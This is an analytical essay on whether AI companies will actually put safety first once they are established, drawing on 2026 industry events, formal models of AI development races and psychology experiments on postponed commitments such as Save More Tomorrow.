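# Postponed safety commitments at AI companies and the effect of growth on them

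## The claim that safety will come first once a company is established

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best-known are American: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Some have grown very fast. Anthropic opened in 2021, and Dubach's *Two Anthropics* put its valuation at $380 billion five years later. Its prospectus for a stock market listing leaked in September 2026. In it, the company laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI was then reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

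Companies that warn of such risks have to explain why they still build the technology, and do so quickly. One common explanation is that a company must become large, rich or technically leading before it can prioritize safety and persuade others to follow. The deferral claim is that an AI company will put safety first once it is established, and that growing first is therefore right. Whether this is true depends largely on how growth affects a company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

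### Safety commitments and what they cost

A safety commitment is a company's public statement of what it will or won't do to limit harm from its AI. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists its four parts: internal controls that track dangerous abilities and block cyberattacks, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The signers had already adopted several of these practices.

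Other commitments apply only under certain conditions. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to add safeguards or stop when a model reaches a stated level of capability. Anthropic included such promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk that it first published in September 2023 and has since loosened.

Reducing risk can require a company to give up revenue, time, computing power or competitive position. Anthropic gives up revenue by declining to sell to companies based in China, and it gave up time when it delayed its Mythos model. Both decisions are on a list that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the list. Safety researchers also compete with everyone else at AI companies for scarce computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked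 on controlling AI systems smarter than people, reportedly lost out when computing power ran short.

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon weakened its competitive position. Finley (2026) reports in *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* that Amodei would not back down over the possible use of Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The government labeled the company a supply chain risk, and on September 25, 2026 a federal appeals court let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems, which leaves rivals free to take that business.

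The claim that safety will come first once a company is established matters only for measures that cost the company more than they return. Some safety work pays for itself, since customers want models that do what they ask. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further at the signing of the accord, saying, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict." If that were true of every safety measure, no company would have a reason to postpone any.

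### The case for growing first

The best version of the argument starts from Amodei's point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Because many actors can build powerful AI, a careful company that stays out removes its own care from AI development but leaves most of the danger in place.

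The argument for postponing safety is that a small company that takes every precaution falls behind, and its caution then covers a shrinking share of the AI people use. A company that keeps up can devote its resources to safety later, when models are more dangerous and each precaution prevents more harm. The argument is reasonable, but its weakness is the assumption that the company will still want to do this when the time comes.

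People who hold the claim mean at least three different things by being established.

One version of the claim is that growth will give a company the resources for safety work. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has described his own policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He accepted that it was fair to ask why he would fund what worries him, and answered in part that prominent AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere. For a company, the resource may instead be time, gained by getting ahead of competitors. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous critique, infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and "burn its lead" on alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

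Amodei is the main advocate of the norm-setting version, which he calls the "race to the top". In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, publicly asked what sort of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things it had said or done, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei replied that a good fraction of what Calvin criticized followed from a strategy the company had held for years, which was that Anthropic could raise standards across the industry by showing that the technology can be built responsibly. He wrote that the forces involved are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier", and that he had learned this repeatedly.

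Amodei has elsewhere explained the mechanism as a kind of gravitational pull. If a leading company does well on safety, regulators notice, some researchers prefer to work there, and customers may come to expect the same from others, so rivals have a reason to copy it. But he added the condition that the leader must do this without sacrificing competitiveness, which limits the safeguards that can spread this way. Rivals will copy a safeguard that turned out to be inexpensive, but if it cost the leader six months of sales, they will mainly learn how much they could lose by adopting it.

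It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's rivals have imitated its safety practices. CA23, otherwise a critic, grants that Anthropic has probably led some competitors to adopt better safety practices than they would have on their own. Dubach objects that similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not prove Anthropic's influence, because all of the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. Better evidence would be a burdensome measure that a rival adopted soon after Anthropic did, without pressure from customers or a forthcoming law.

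The access version of the claim is that government officials listen to major companies more than to small ones or to activists. CA23 lists this among the points in Anthropic's favor, calling commercial success extremely useful for policy influence. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53, a California law on AI safety, at a time when backing regulation was politically dangerous for the company.

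Events in Washington in 2026 are less encouraging. In August, according to Fortune (2026), President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks dismissed the idea of a regulatory agency as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licenses. Sacks argued that models would have to queue for approval and that the United States would handicap itself against China. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump planned to dine with him on September 27, and two days later Amodei signed the accord at the White House. Basu summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, with a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as companies accepting responsibility. Anthropic had access, but the result was closer to what Sacks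 wanted. The Californian success dates from 2025, when Anthropic was considerably smaller, so these two cases give little reason to think that its influence on governments grows with its size.

The bluntest statement of the deferral claim also dates from that episode. The eighth item on Calvin's list is "You can't do safety from second place," which he attributes to Anthropic as a comment made after the accord. Mowshowitz, who reproduced the list, does not name the speaker. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's reply took responsibility for the remark and two other items as things the company could have handled better.

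Read literally, the remark conflicts with the race to the top. If only the leading company can do safety, its competitors cannot copy its safeguards, so its example cannot influence them. A milder reading is that a company in second place can adopt safeguards but cannot set the standard. This is coherent and fits Amodei's reply, but it concerns power over other companies and gives no reason for a company in second place to postpone its own precautions.

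### The "seat at the table" as critics describe it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the web forum LessWrong, gave an unfriendly summary of the same plan in 2023. As he understood it, Anthropic's people saw themselves as the good guys and expected that if they did a lot of research on AI capabilities, "we will have a seat at the table when AI gets really dangerous". They would then be more careful and reasonable than everyone else there, and this would somehow decide the outcome. Habryka did not think the plan was inherently doomed, but he thought it depended entirely on the character of the company's leaders, which he had little means of judging. Without trust in them, he argued, Anthropic only adds another competitor to an arms race.

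Other critics would point to a company's funding rather than its character. Training a frontier model takes sums that only the largest technology companies and investors can supply, and they expect a return. They have little reason to put billions of dollars into a model that its developer might withhold for altruistic reasons when another developer would release it. Since they can take their money and chips elsewhere, even a company that cares about safety has to behave as if it cared about profit, or lose its position in the industry. On this view, the company does become established, but its backers decide how it may use its influence.

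Suppliers can also criticize a company publicly. In 2025, when Anthropic was pressing for export controls on advanced chips, Nvidia accused Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture" and told Fortune (2025) that his stance was "not a 'race to the top'". Growth could weaken or strengthen this pressure. A company with large revenues needs less from investors, and one that designs its own chips, as Anthropic has begun to do, needs less from Nvidia. But a company that has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power has to keep selling to pay for it.

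Competition may keep a company from putting safety first even without pressure from backers. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If Benton is right, becoming established does not ease this pressure, since the leading company has the most to lose.

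Critics also question how companies use their influence once they have it. Experts and former government evaluators in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suspected both companies of courting public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Mowshowitz judged that a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked that autumn, was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argued that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. This argument is uncomfortable for defenders because it doesn't depend on bad faith, since even sincere people may find it easiest to conclude that what helps the company helps the world.

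### Ability, willingness and leverage

Much of the dispute conflates three things that can grow separately. A company's ability to make sacrifices is how much it could give up and still survive as a serious competitor. Its willingness to make them is how much it would give up for a given reduction in risk. Its leverage is its power to change what rivals, customers or governments do.

Suppose a company with $1 billion in revenue spends $50 million on safety, then grows to $50 billion in revenue and spends $500 million. Defenders could cite the tenfold rise in safety spending and critics the fall in its share of revenue from 5 percent to 1 percent, but neither figure settles whether the company is putting safety first. A good method for testing models costs about the same to invent however many people use it, so a falling share need not mean neglect. But more capable models may need far more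 testing, in which case even a tenfold rise could leave the company less safe than before.

Wealth also does not guarantee that a company will be able to delay its work for safety. CA23 estimates that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than a month, and a company that pauses for longer than its lead loses first place. A company worth $2 trillion might therefore be able to afford almost any safety budget but still be unable to accept a six-week delay, at least if it believes that second place is worthless. Leverage could help here, since a company that persuaded its rivals to pause as well would not fall behind. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic was willing to accept a loss but had very little leverage, and the government did not change course.

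If growth makes a company more willing to put safety first, we should see it accept larger sacrifices relative to its means as it grows, keep its promises when they start to constrain it, and make new ones that are harder to get out of. The strongest evidence would be sacrifices that no law required, that no rival matched, and that brought in no customers.

Total spending on safety may well rise even if growth makes a company less willing to put safety first, so totals are poor evidence. Signs of weakening willingness would be a falling share of computing power for safety, if-then commitments that soften as models approach the level that triggers them, and promises that come to depend on what competitors do. Release delays would probably also become rarer or shorter as each week of sales became more valuable.

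Growth might also change which safety measures a company chooses while leaving its willingness to take them about the same. A rich company can give up money more easily than time, so it would publish longer reports, hire auditors, build better filters against misuse and give away stock, but become more reluctant to hold back a model. Amodei's list partly fits this pattern. Of the nine items in Mowshowitz's summary of it, only the delay to Mythos clearly slowed Anthropic down. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single list drawn up by the company's own chief executive, and we would need a comparable list from Anthropic's early years to show any change.

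In all of these comparisons, it is hard to tell why a company added safeguards. As the companies grew, their models became more dangerous and governments began to pass laws, so a company may add safeguards because it is richer, more worried about the risks or legally required to. Companies in older industries, where size and danger did not rise together in this way, can help to separate these causes.

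The deferral claim is harder still to test because "once established" usually comes without a date, a sum of money or a market share. In 2022, outsiders who discussed the matter with Amodei came away with the impression, though not a written promise, that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, so that it could stay in the race without feeding it. By 2026 Amodei was defending a place at the frontier as the condition for influence, and a remark attributed to his company ruled out second place altogether. The plan in CA23's reconstruction has a trigger, the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control, but Anthropic decides when it has reached that point. A place at the frontier also depends on rivals, who can take it back with their next model, so a company that has just reached it can always find a reason to postpone its safety commitments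 until it has built one more model.

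## Models of when waiting pays and when it never ends

A company that keeps postponing sacrifices for safety until it has built one more AI model may have good reasons to wait, or it may be fooling itself. Economists and philosophers have simple models of both cases, mostly about individuals. A person can postpone a worthwhile task forever because of a bias toward the present. Someone without that bias can do the same if the reward for waiting keeps growing. For a company, the gain from growing first also depends on its rivals.

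### Present bias and the plan that renews itself

Present bias means giving more weight to costs and benefits that fall now than to all later ones. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin gave the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. In February, virtually everyone would choose April 1, but when that day arrives, most people are apt to put the job off. Ordinary impatience can't explain the change, because someone who is merely impatient ranks the two dates the same way whenever you ask.

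O'Donoghue and Rabin used a model with two numbers, which economists call the quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta model. Delta (δ) is ordinary discounting: each further year of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by δ. Beta (β) multiplies everything that does not happen right now, whether it is one year away or twenty. If u₀ is the payoff today, u₁ the payoff in a year and so on, the person values the whole series at

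u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

When β is 1 there is no bias, and the lower it is, the stronger the pull of the present.

Suppose a safety measure costs a company 10 now and yields 15 a year later, with β at 0.6 and δ at 1. Acting today is worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1. Acting next year looks worth 0.6 × (−10 + 15) = 3, because both the cost and the benefit are then in the future and β shrinks them equally. So the company plans to act next year. When next year comes, the values are the same, so the company postpones the measure again. It does this every year, each time sincerely intending to act the next.

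The harm the bias does depends partly on whether people foresee it. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they believe they will be free of the bias in future, and sophisticated if they know they won't be. In their example, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and β is one half. An unbiased person writes the report in the first week and misses the worst film. A naive person compares losing 3 now with half of 5 next week, goes to the cinema, and repeats the mistake until week four, when they have to miss the best film. A sophisticated person foresees that they would put the report off in week three, so they write it in week two.

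Self-knowledge may still not be a reliable remedy for procrastination. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) sorted participants into types and had them do a task on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants, who were predicted to do it earlier than the naive ones, did it significantly later. So leaders who speak frankly about commercial temptation may not be better protected against it.

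Large ambitions can make procrastination worse. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) models people who choose which task to do as well as when to do it. They pick the task by its long-run value, but whether they ever do it depends on its immediate cost and on what they lose by a short delay.

Suppose a naive company has ten years ahead of it and can adopt one of two measures. A modest one costs 1 and prevents harm worth 1 a year, and an ambitious one costs 10 and prevents harm worth 4 a year. With β at 0.6, delaying a measure by a year seems to save 40 percent of its cost and lose 60 percent of a year's benefit. Delaying the modest measure therefore seems to save 0.4 and lose 0.6, so a company with no other option adopts it at once. Delaying the ambitious measure seems to save 4 and lose 2.4, so the company waits. If both are available, it plans to adopt the ambitious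 one, does nothing for six years, and settles for the modest one when four years are left. An AI company that plans to eventually devote its whole lead to alignment research could neglect modest precautions in the same way.

### Binding commitments as a test

In the example with a cost of 10 and a benefit of 15, even a sophisticated company fails to act, because acting today is worth −1 and never acting is worth 0. Because it knows it will fail, it has a reason to want a commitment device, an arrangement made now that penalizes or prevents backing out later. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) illustrates the idea with the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to his ship so he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

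A binding promise to act next year is worth 3 to the company today. So if the company sincerely intends to act later, it should accept a binding commitment now, while the sacrifice is still in the future. Psychologists call this kind of choice future lock-in, and the Save More Tomorrow pension plan applies the same idea to saving.

A company's refusal to bind itself is limited evidence of its intentions. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out in a footnote that naive people expect to behave well anyway, so they see no need to bind themselves. Even a small legal fee would deter them. A company may also not know what next year's models will require, and a promise to run a particular test could commit it to one that turns out to be useless.

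Still, companies have a reason to bind themselves that the person with the report lacks, because others are watching them. A firm promise could reassure regulators, and in some models it slows rivals down. A company that is certain it will act anyway gives up almost nothing by making one. If it is unsure about the details, it can promise to act once a condition is met or to follow an outside judge's decision. A company that refuses even this is asking others to rely on a prediction about its conduct that it won't commit to.

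### Waiting that is right every year

Someone may also wait because waiting really is better. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the philosopher John Pollock's 1983 puzzle about a bottle of wine that improves forever. The wine would always be better a day later, but if you always wait, you never drink it. Landesman (1995), in *When to terminate a charitable trust?*, found the same problem in philanthropy. If a trust's money grows faster than the need it is meant to relieve, a later payout always helps more people, so there is no right date to pay out.

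In a case close to the argument for growing first, a safety measure's cost starts at 10 and rises by 50 percent a year, while its benefit starts at 15 and doubles every year. The case assumes no bias and no discounting.

| Year | Cost | Benefit | Net value | Acting beats waiting a year if the chance of losing the opportunity exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 67% |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 60% |
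| 3 | 22.5 | 60 | 37.5 | 57% |
| 4 | 33.75 | 120 | 86.25 | 54% |

Net value rises every year, so waiting is always better unless the company might lose the opportunity, for instance through a disaster or a change of owners. In year one, the company chooses between a net value of 5 now and 15 next year, so acting is better only if the chance of loss within the year is above two thirds. This threshold falls toward 50 percent in later years. With a steady 62 percent risk each year, the company should wait one year and then act.

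By the same reasoning, a company facing a steady yearly risk of 50 percent or less should wait forever. This is odd, since an opportunity with a 50 percent chance of vanishing each year has less than one chance in a thousand of lasting ten years. Each decision to wait is better than acting today, but a company that always waits gets nothing. It would do much better to fix a date in advance. At a 50 percent yearly risk, a plan to act after ten years has an expected value of 14.4, compared with 5 for acting now.

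Slower growth also ends the wait. If the benefit stopped growing at 60 in year three while the cost kept rising, the net value would drop to 26.25 in year four, so year three would be the best time to act. A deadline would also end the wait, although a company with these payoffs would not act until the deadline arrived.

The conclusion holds only if the benefit grows very fast and the measure would have prevented no harm during the wait. Both conditions are doubtful for AI. If models become dangerous so quickly that a precaution doubles in value each year, the chance of a disaster before the company acts presumably rises too.

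These payoffs also complicate the binding test. An unbiased company would refuse to bind itself to act next year because the year after looks better, and it would refuse that date for the same reason. But it would lose nothing by binding itself to act as soon as waiting another year is no longer better than acting.

### Leverage and the size of a lead

Growth gives a company leverage over its rivals only if they grow more slowly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models companies competing for a commercial prize, with odds that depend only on the differences between their arrival dates. With Gan's numbers, each of three level companies has a one-third chance of winning, and a company that gets a year ahead of the other two has a 55 percent chance. If all three start level and each arrives a year earlier, their chances stay at one third. Leverage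 over governments may depend more on a company's absolute size.

A lead can also be hard to keep. An article in Lawfare argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because they rapidly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best formal support for the deferral claim. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a capability by chance and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The term e measures enmity, from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where they find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

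If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader has a lead of Δ and a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If the second team holds back, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The leader can therefore raise s until these two amounts are equal, at s = Δ/e. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 gives complete safety.

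So a team with a large lead is more cautious, even if it cares only about its own payoff. The deferral claim depends on this. But teams in this model get their leads by luck, without having to take risks, so the result doesn't support cutting safety now to be ahead later.

How cautious teams are also depends on how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 83 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to 42 percent. A company that thinks only it can be trusted with powerful AI has high enmity and needs a larger lead before it will be careful.

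### Why a leader may keep racing

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

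Whether restraint can last depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh sum up as an effective hazard. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with safety research cannot sustain a permanent slowdown in equilibria where they respond only to current positions. If it is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing by both firms is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while. Between the two values, either pattern can persist.

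In one of their examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two evenly matched firms would both be better off with restraint. But if a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races, it gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. That small difference is enough to keep the race going.

Even in the pattern with restraint, the leader does not always pause. When safety research is only slightly behind, the leader stops and lets the follower catch up, sometimes after racing a bit further. This resembles the plan to race ahead and then "burn" the lead that CA23 attributes to Anthropic, and here it can be the most profitable course. When safety research is far behind, the leader races on forever, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth and the risk from existing models would continue throughout it. A company that grows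 first while safety research lags may therefore reach a point where stopping is no longer profitable.

That conclusion depends on g, which the firms cannot change. Faster safety research favors restraint, so growth would look better than it does in this model if a rich company could speed up that research substantially.

Secrecy also has a different effect when firms can respond to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, because nobody finds out that a rival is close behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay between building an AI system and deploying it lets a firm build up a hidden lead before its rival can react, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is probably the better guide to AI companies, since they watch and respond to each other.

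### Whether greater danger slows the race

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that companies won't slow down by themselves, even when the danger is great. In the theory of investment under uncertainty, a company benefits from delaying a costly step it can't reverse, because it may learn something in the meantime. Tan adds a rival who could take the whole prize and a catastrophe that would ruin both companies. Since a company suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it, the loss counts equally against deploying and waiting, and so doesn't affect when the company deploys. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which companies deploy even though they expect to lose by it. AI companies reason in a similar way when they tie their own safety commitments to what rivals do.

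The cancellation holds only if a company's own restraint does almost nothing to reduce the total risk and coming second is worth almost nothing. If either assumption fails, waiting regains some value. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of being first can cause premature deployment, but firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader's pause does reduce the risk, a greater hazard makes restraint easier to sustain.

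Gan's model lies between these positions, because each company takes into account its own share of the danger its speed adds. In the model, three competing companies get through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 percent. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The speed of the race is also an assumption, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that companies would put half their computing power into making models more capable.

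The comparisons within the model are more useful. When Gan raised every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the companies also put more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would have been 4.1 percent. A richer industry could therefore spend much more on safety and lose part of the benefit to faster development. When a single company slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals slowed only part of the way.

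In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about the effects of both extra money and setting an example. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety. More resources per firm always bring powerful AI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a critical market size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then afford more safety work alongside development. This supports the version of the deferral claim in which growth pays for safety, but only in a concentrated industry.

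In the same model, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. Its influence comes from their belief in the commitment, so it does not need to become dominant first. Gan reaches a more pessimistic result by modeling differently how one company's restraint changes its rivals' chances of winning. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what every surviving company keeps.

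*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how people behave in such a race. It analyzes the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player moved one step forward by choosing safe development or one and a half steps by choosing unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback.

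Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often, as the deferral claim would predict, but only if their previous choice had been safe. If companies behave similarly, a company that gets ahead by neglecting safety is the least likely to become careful once it leads. The evidence is weak. The effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after finding no support for their preregistered hypotheses.

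### A company is not a single chooser

All of these models treat a company as a single decision maker with one set of preferences. For present bias, this matters less than it may seem, because successive managements are a bit like generations. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the beta-delta formula in 1968 to study altruism between generations, and others later applied it to individuals. If today's executives bear the cost of a delayed release and their successors get most of the benefit, the company can behave as if β were below 1 even though nobody in it is biased.

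The binding test becomes more important for the same reason. A naive person who promises to act later is predicting their own conduct, but a founder who makes the same promise is predicting the conduct of future executives, directors and investors. Some of these people have not yet joined the company and may think a rival's victory would be much better or worse than the founder does. The founder's sincerity is weak evidence of what they will do. A personal pledge lapses when the founder leaves or loses control, whereas a contract that an outsider can enforce also binds the founder's successors.

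## Experiments on postponed intentions, success and power

How much to trust a promise to put safety first later depends on whether people make the sacrifices they have postponed, and on whether success changes them. Psychologists have run experiments on both questions, mostly with students, online workers and employees saving for retirement. Other researchers repeated some of the best-known experiments and did not get the same results, and in one case the data were fake.

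### Support for sacrifices that start later

People are more likely to support a choice they think they should make but don't want to make if it takes effect later. Rogers and Bazerman (2008) showed this in four experiments, reported in *Future lock-in*. More than 900 people took part, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. In one experiment, participants read about a law that would raise fuel prices to reduce consumption. The half who read that it would take effect in a few years supported it more than the half who read that it would take effect as soon as possible.

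According to Milkman and colleagues, the other policies that Rogers and Bazerman used would have increased the participant's savings or charitable donations, limited fishing but made seafood more expensive, or moved the participant's workplace to an area that was better for business but unappealing to live in.

A field test by the economist Anna Breman is useful because it involved real money, whereas backing a law in an experiment costs nothing. Breman studied monthly donors to a large charity who had agreed to give more. Donors asked to start in two months raised their donations by 32 percent more than those asked to start in one month.

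Rogers and Bazerman partly explain their result with construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant things. On this account, a fuel law that starts in two years makes people think of cleaner air, while one that starts next month makes them think of the price at the pump. The theory is in doubt, and Calderon, Mac Giolla, Ask and colleagues (2026) tested it on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*.

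Psychologists usually express an effect as the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Calderon and colleagues report that the effect of distance in time was 0.92 in the original study of the theory and 0.08 in the new one. Defenders of the theory blame the smaller effect on inattentive participants, poor translations and weak manipulations, and report a new experiment in which distance in time did matter. The dispute is more about why people prefer a later sacrifice than about whether they do, because present bias also predicts that preference.

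Executives who say today that they will hold back a dangerous model in three years may therefore mean it, since the lost sales are still far away. But Rogers was writing about "binding choices that will go into effect in the future". A company that only announces an intention will decide again when the lost sales are close.

In *Beware Commitment*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that we talk idealistically about distant matters, act practically on near ones, and avoid contracts that would force the two to match. Hanson suspects that we like it this way, but bases the argument on speculation about our forager ancestors. Some people do choose to bind themselves. Milkman and colleagues describe a bank in the Philippines that offered former clients an account they could not draw on until they reached a date or savings goal they chose. The account paid no extra interest, yet 28 percent accepted.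 Over a year, people who got the offer saved 81 percent more than people who did not. Most people turned the account down, though, even though the money was for their own future.

### Predictions about one's own conduct

*Why We Aren't as Ethical as We Think We Are* (2007), a theoretical paper by the psychologist Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues, divides ethical decisions into prediction, action and evaluation. When people predict what they will do, they think about what they should do. When they act, they do what they want instead. Afterward they remember having behaved better than they did. "Companies typically don't do bad things because they have bad people", co-author Kristina Diekmann told Insurance Journal (2010).

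The paper presents a theory rather than a new experiment, but others have measured the gap. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell University students about an upcoming charity daffodil sale. 83 percent expected to buy at least one flower, and on average they expected 56 percent of their fellow students to do so. After the sale, 43 percent had bought one.

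The students were too optimistic about others, and far more so about themselves. AI companies often doubt that their rivals would be careful with a lead but trust that they would be careful themselves. If executives resemble the students, a company's opinion of its rivals is a better guide to its own future conduct than its opinion of itself. The bias in evaluation also matters, because a company that has postponed its sacrifices will also judge whether it kept its word.

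Expecting to behave well later could make people behave worse now. Milkman and colleagues describe three studies by Khan and Dhar (2007), in which people chose a magazine, a film or a snack. Those who believed they were making the first of several choices picked the virtuous option less often than those who believed they were choosing only once. Khan and Dhar suggest that people feel less guilty about indulging now if they expect to choose virtuously later. Similarly, a sincere plan to put safety first in three years could make it easier to skip a precaution this year. However, small consumer choices are weak evidence about safety decisions at companies, and similar findings have replicated poorly.

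### When postponed commitments work

The best experimental support for postponing a sacrifice comes from a pension plan. The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow for employees who felt they could not afford to save more yet. Employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises. The employer automatically increases their contributions with each rise, so their take-home pay never falls. They can leave the plan at any time.

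*Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) described the first trial of a plan in which employees agreed in advance to save more when they got future pay rises. At a midsize company, an adviser urged employees to start saving more immediately, and offered the plan only to those who declined. Of these, 78 percent joined, and 80 percent of the joiners stayed in through four pay rises. Their average savings rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months. By then, employees who had followed the adviser's first suggestion were saving a little under 9 percent.

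This is what the deferral claim predicts, but the employees sorted themselves into these groups, so they may have differed in other ways. Milkman and colleagues also note that the plan combined several features, including expert advice, a delayed start and automatic deposits, without a test of which ones raised savings.

Other evidence suggests that automation accounted for much of the effect. Rogers and Frey (2014), in *Changing Behavior Beyond the Here and Now*, describe a company where participation in the pension plan rose from 37 to 86 percent after it began enrolling new employees unless they opted out. They explain that such a default largely removes the need to get people to act. Employees don't have to remember a good intention or find the willpower to act on it.

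An AI company could copy the plan by promising that a fixed share of every increase in revenue will go to safety. Suppose it has $1 billion in revenue, spends $50 million on safety, and commits a tenth of any increase. When revenue reaches $50 billion, the safety budget will be $4.95 billion. The company gives up nothing today, and the budget doesn't depend on its being generous later. A similar rule for time would be harder to write, since nobody can say in advance how many weeks of testing a future model will need.

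Offering people the chance to wait can also backfire. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Save More Today or Tomorrow*, worked with four American universities that wanted their employees to save more for retirement. In October 2013, 5,196 employees received one of two mailings at random. One invited them to start saving more now, and the other let them choose between now and a date two to six months away.

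Among employees who could only start now, 7.5 percent did so. Among those who could also choose to start later, 5.6 percent started now, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The later option did not bring in enough extra savers to make up for this. By the following June, the share of employees who had raised their contributions did not differ significantly between the groups, and those with a choice had saved 16.5 percent less, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

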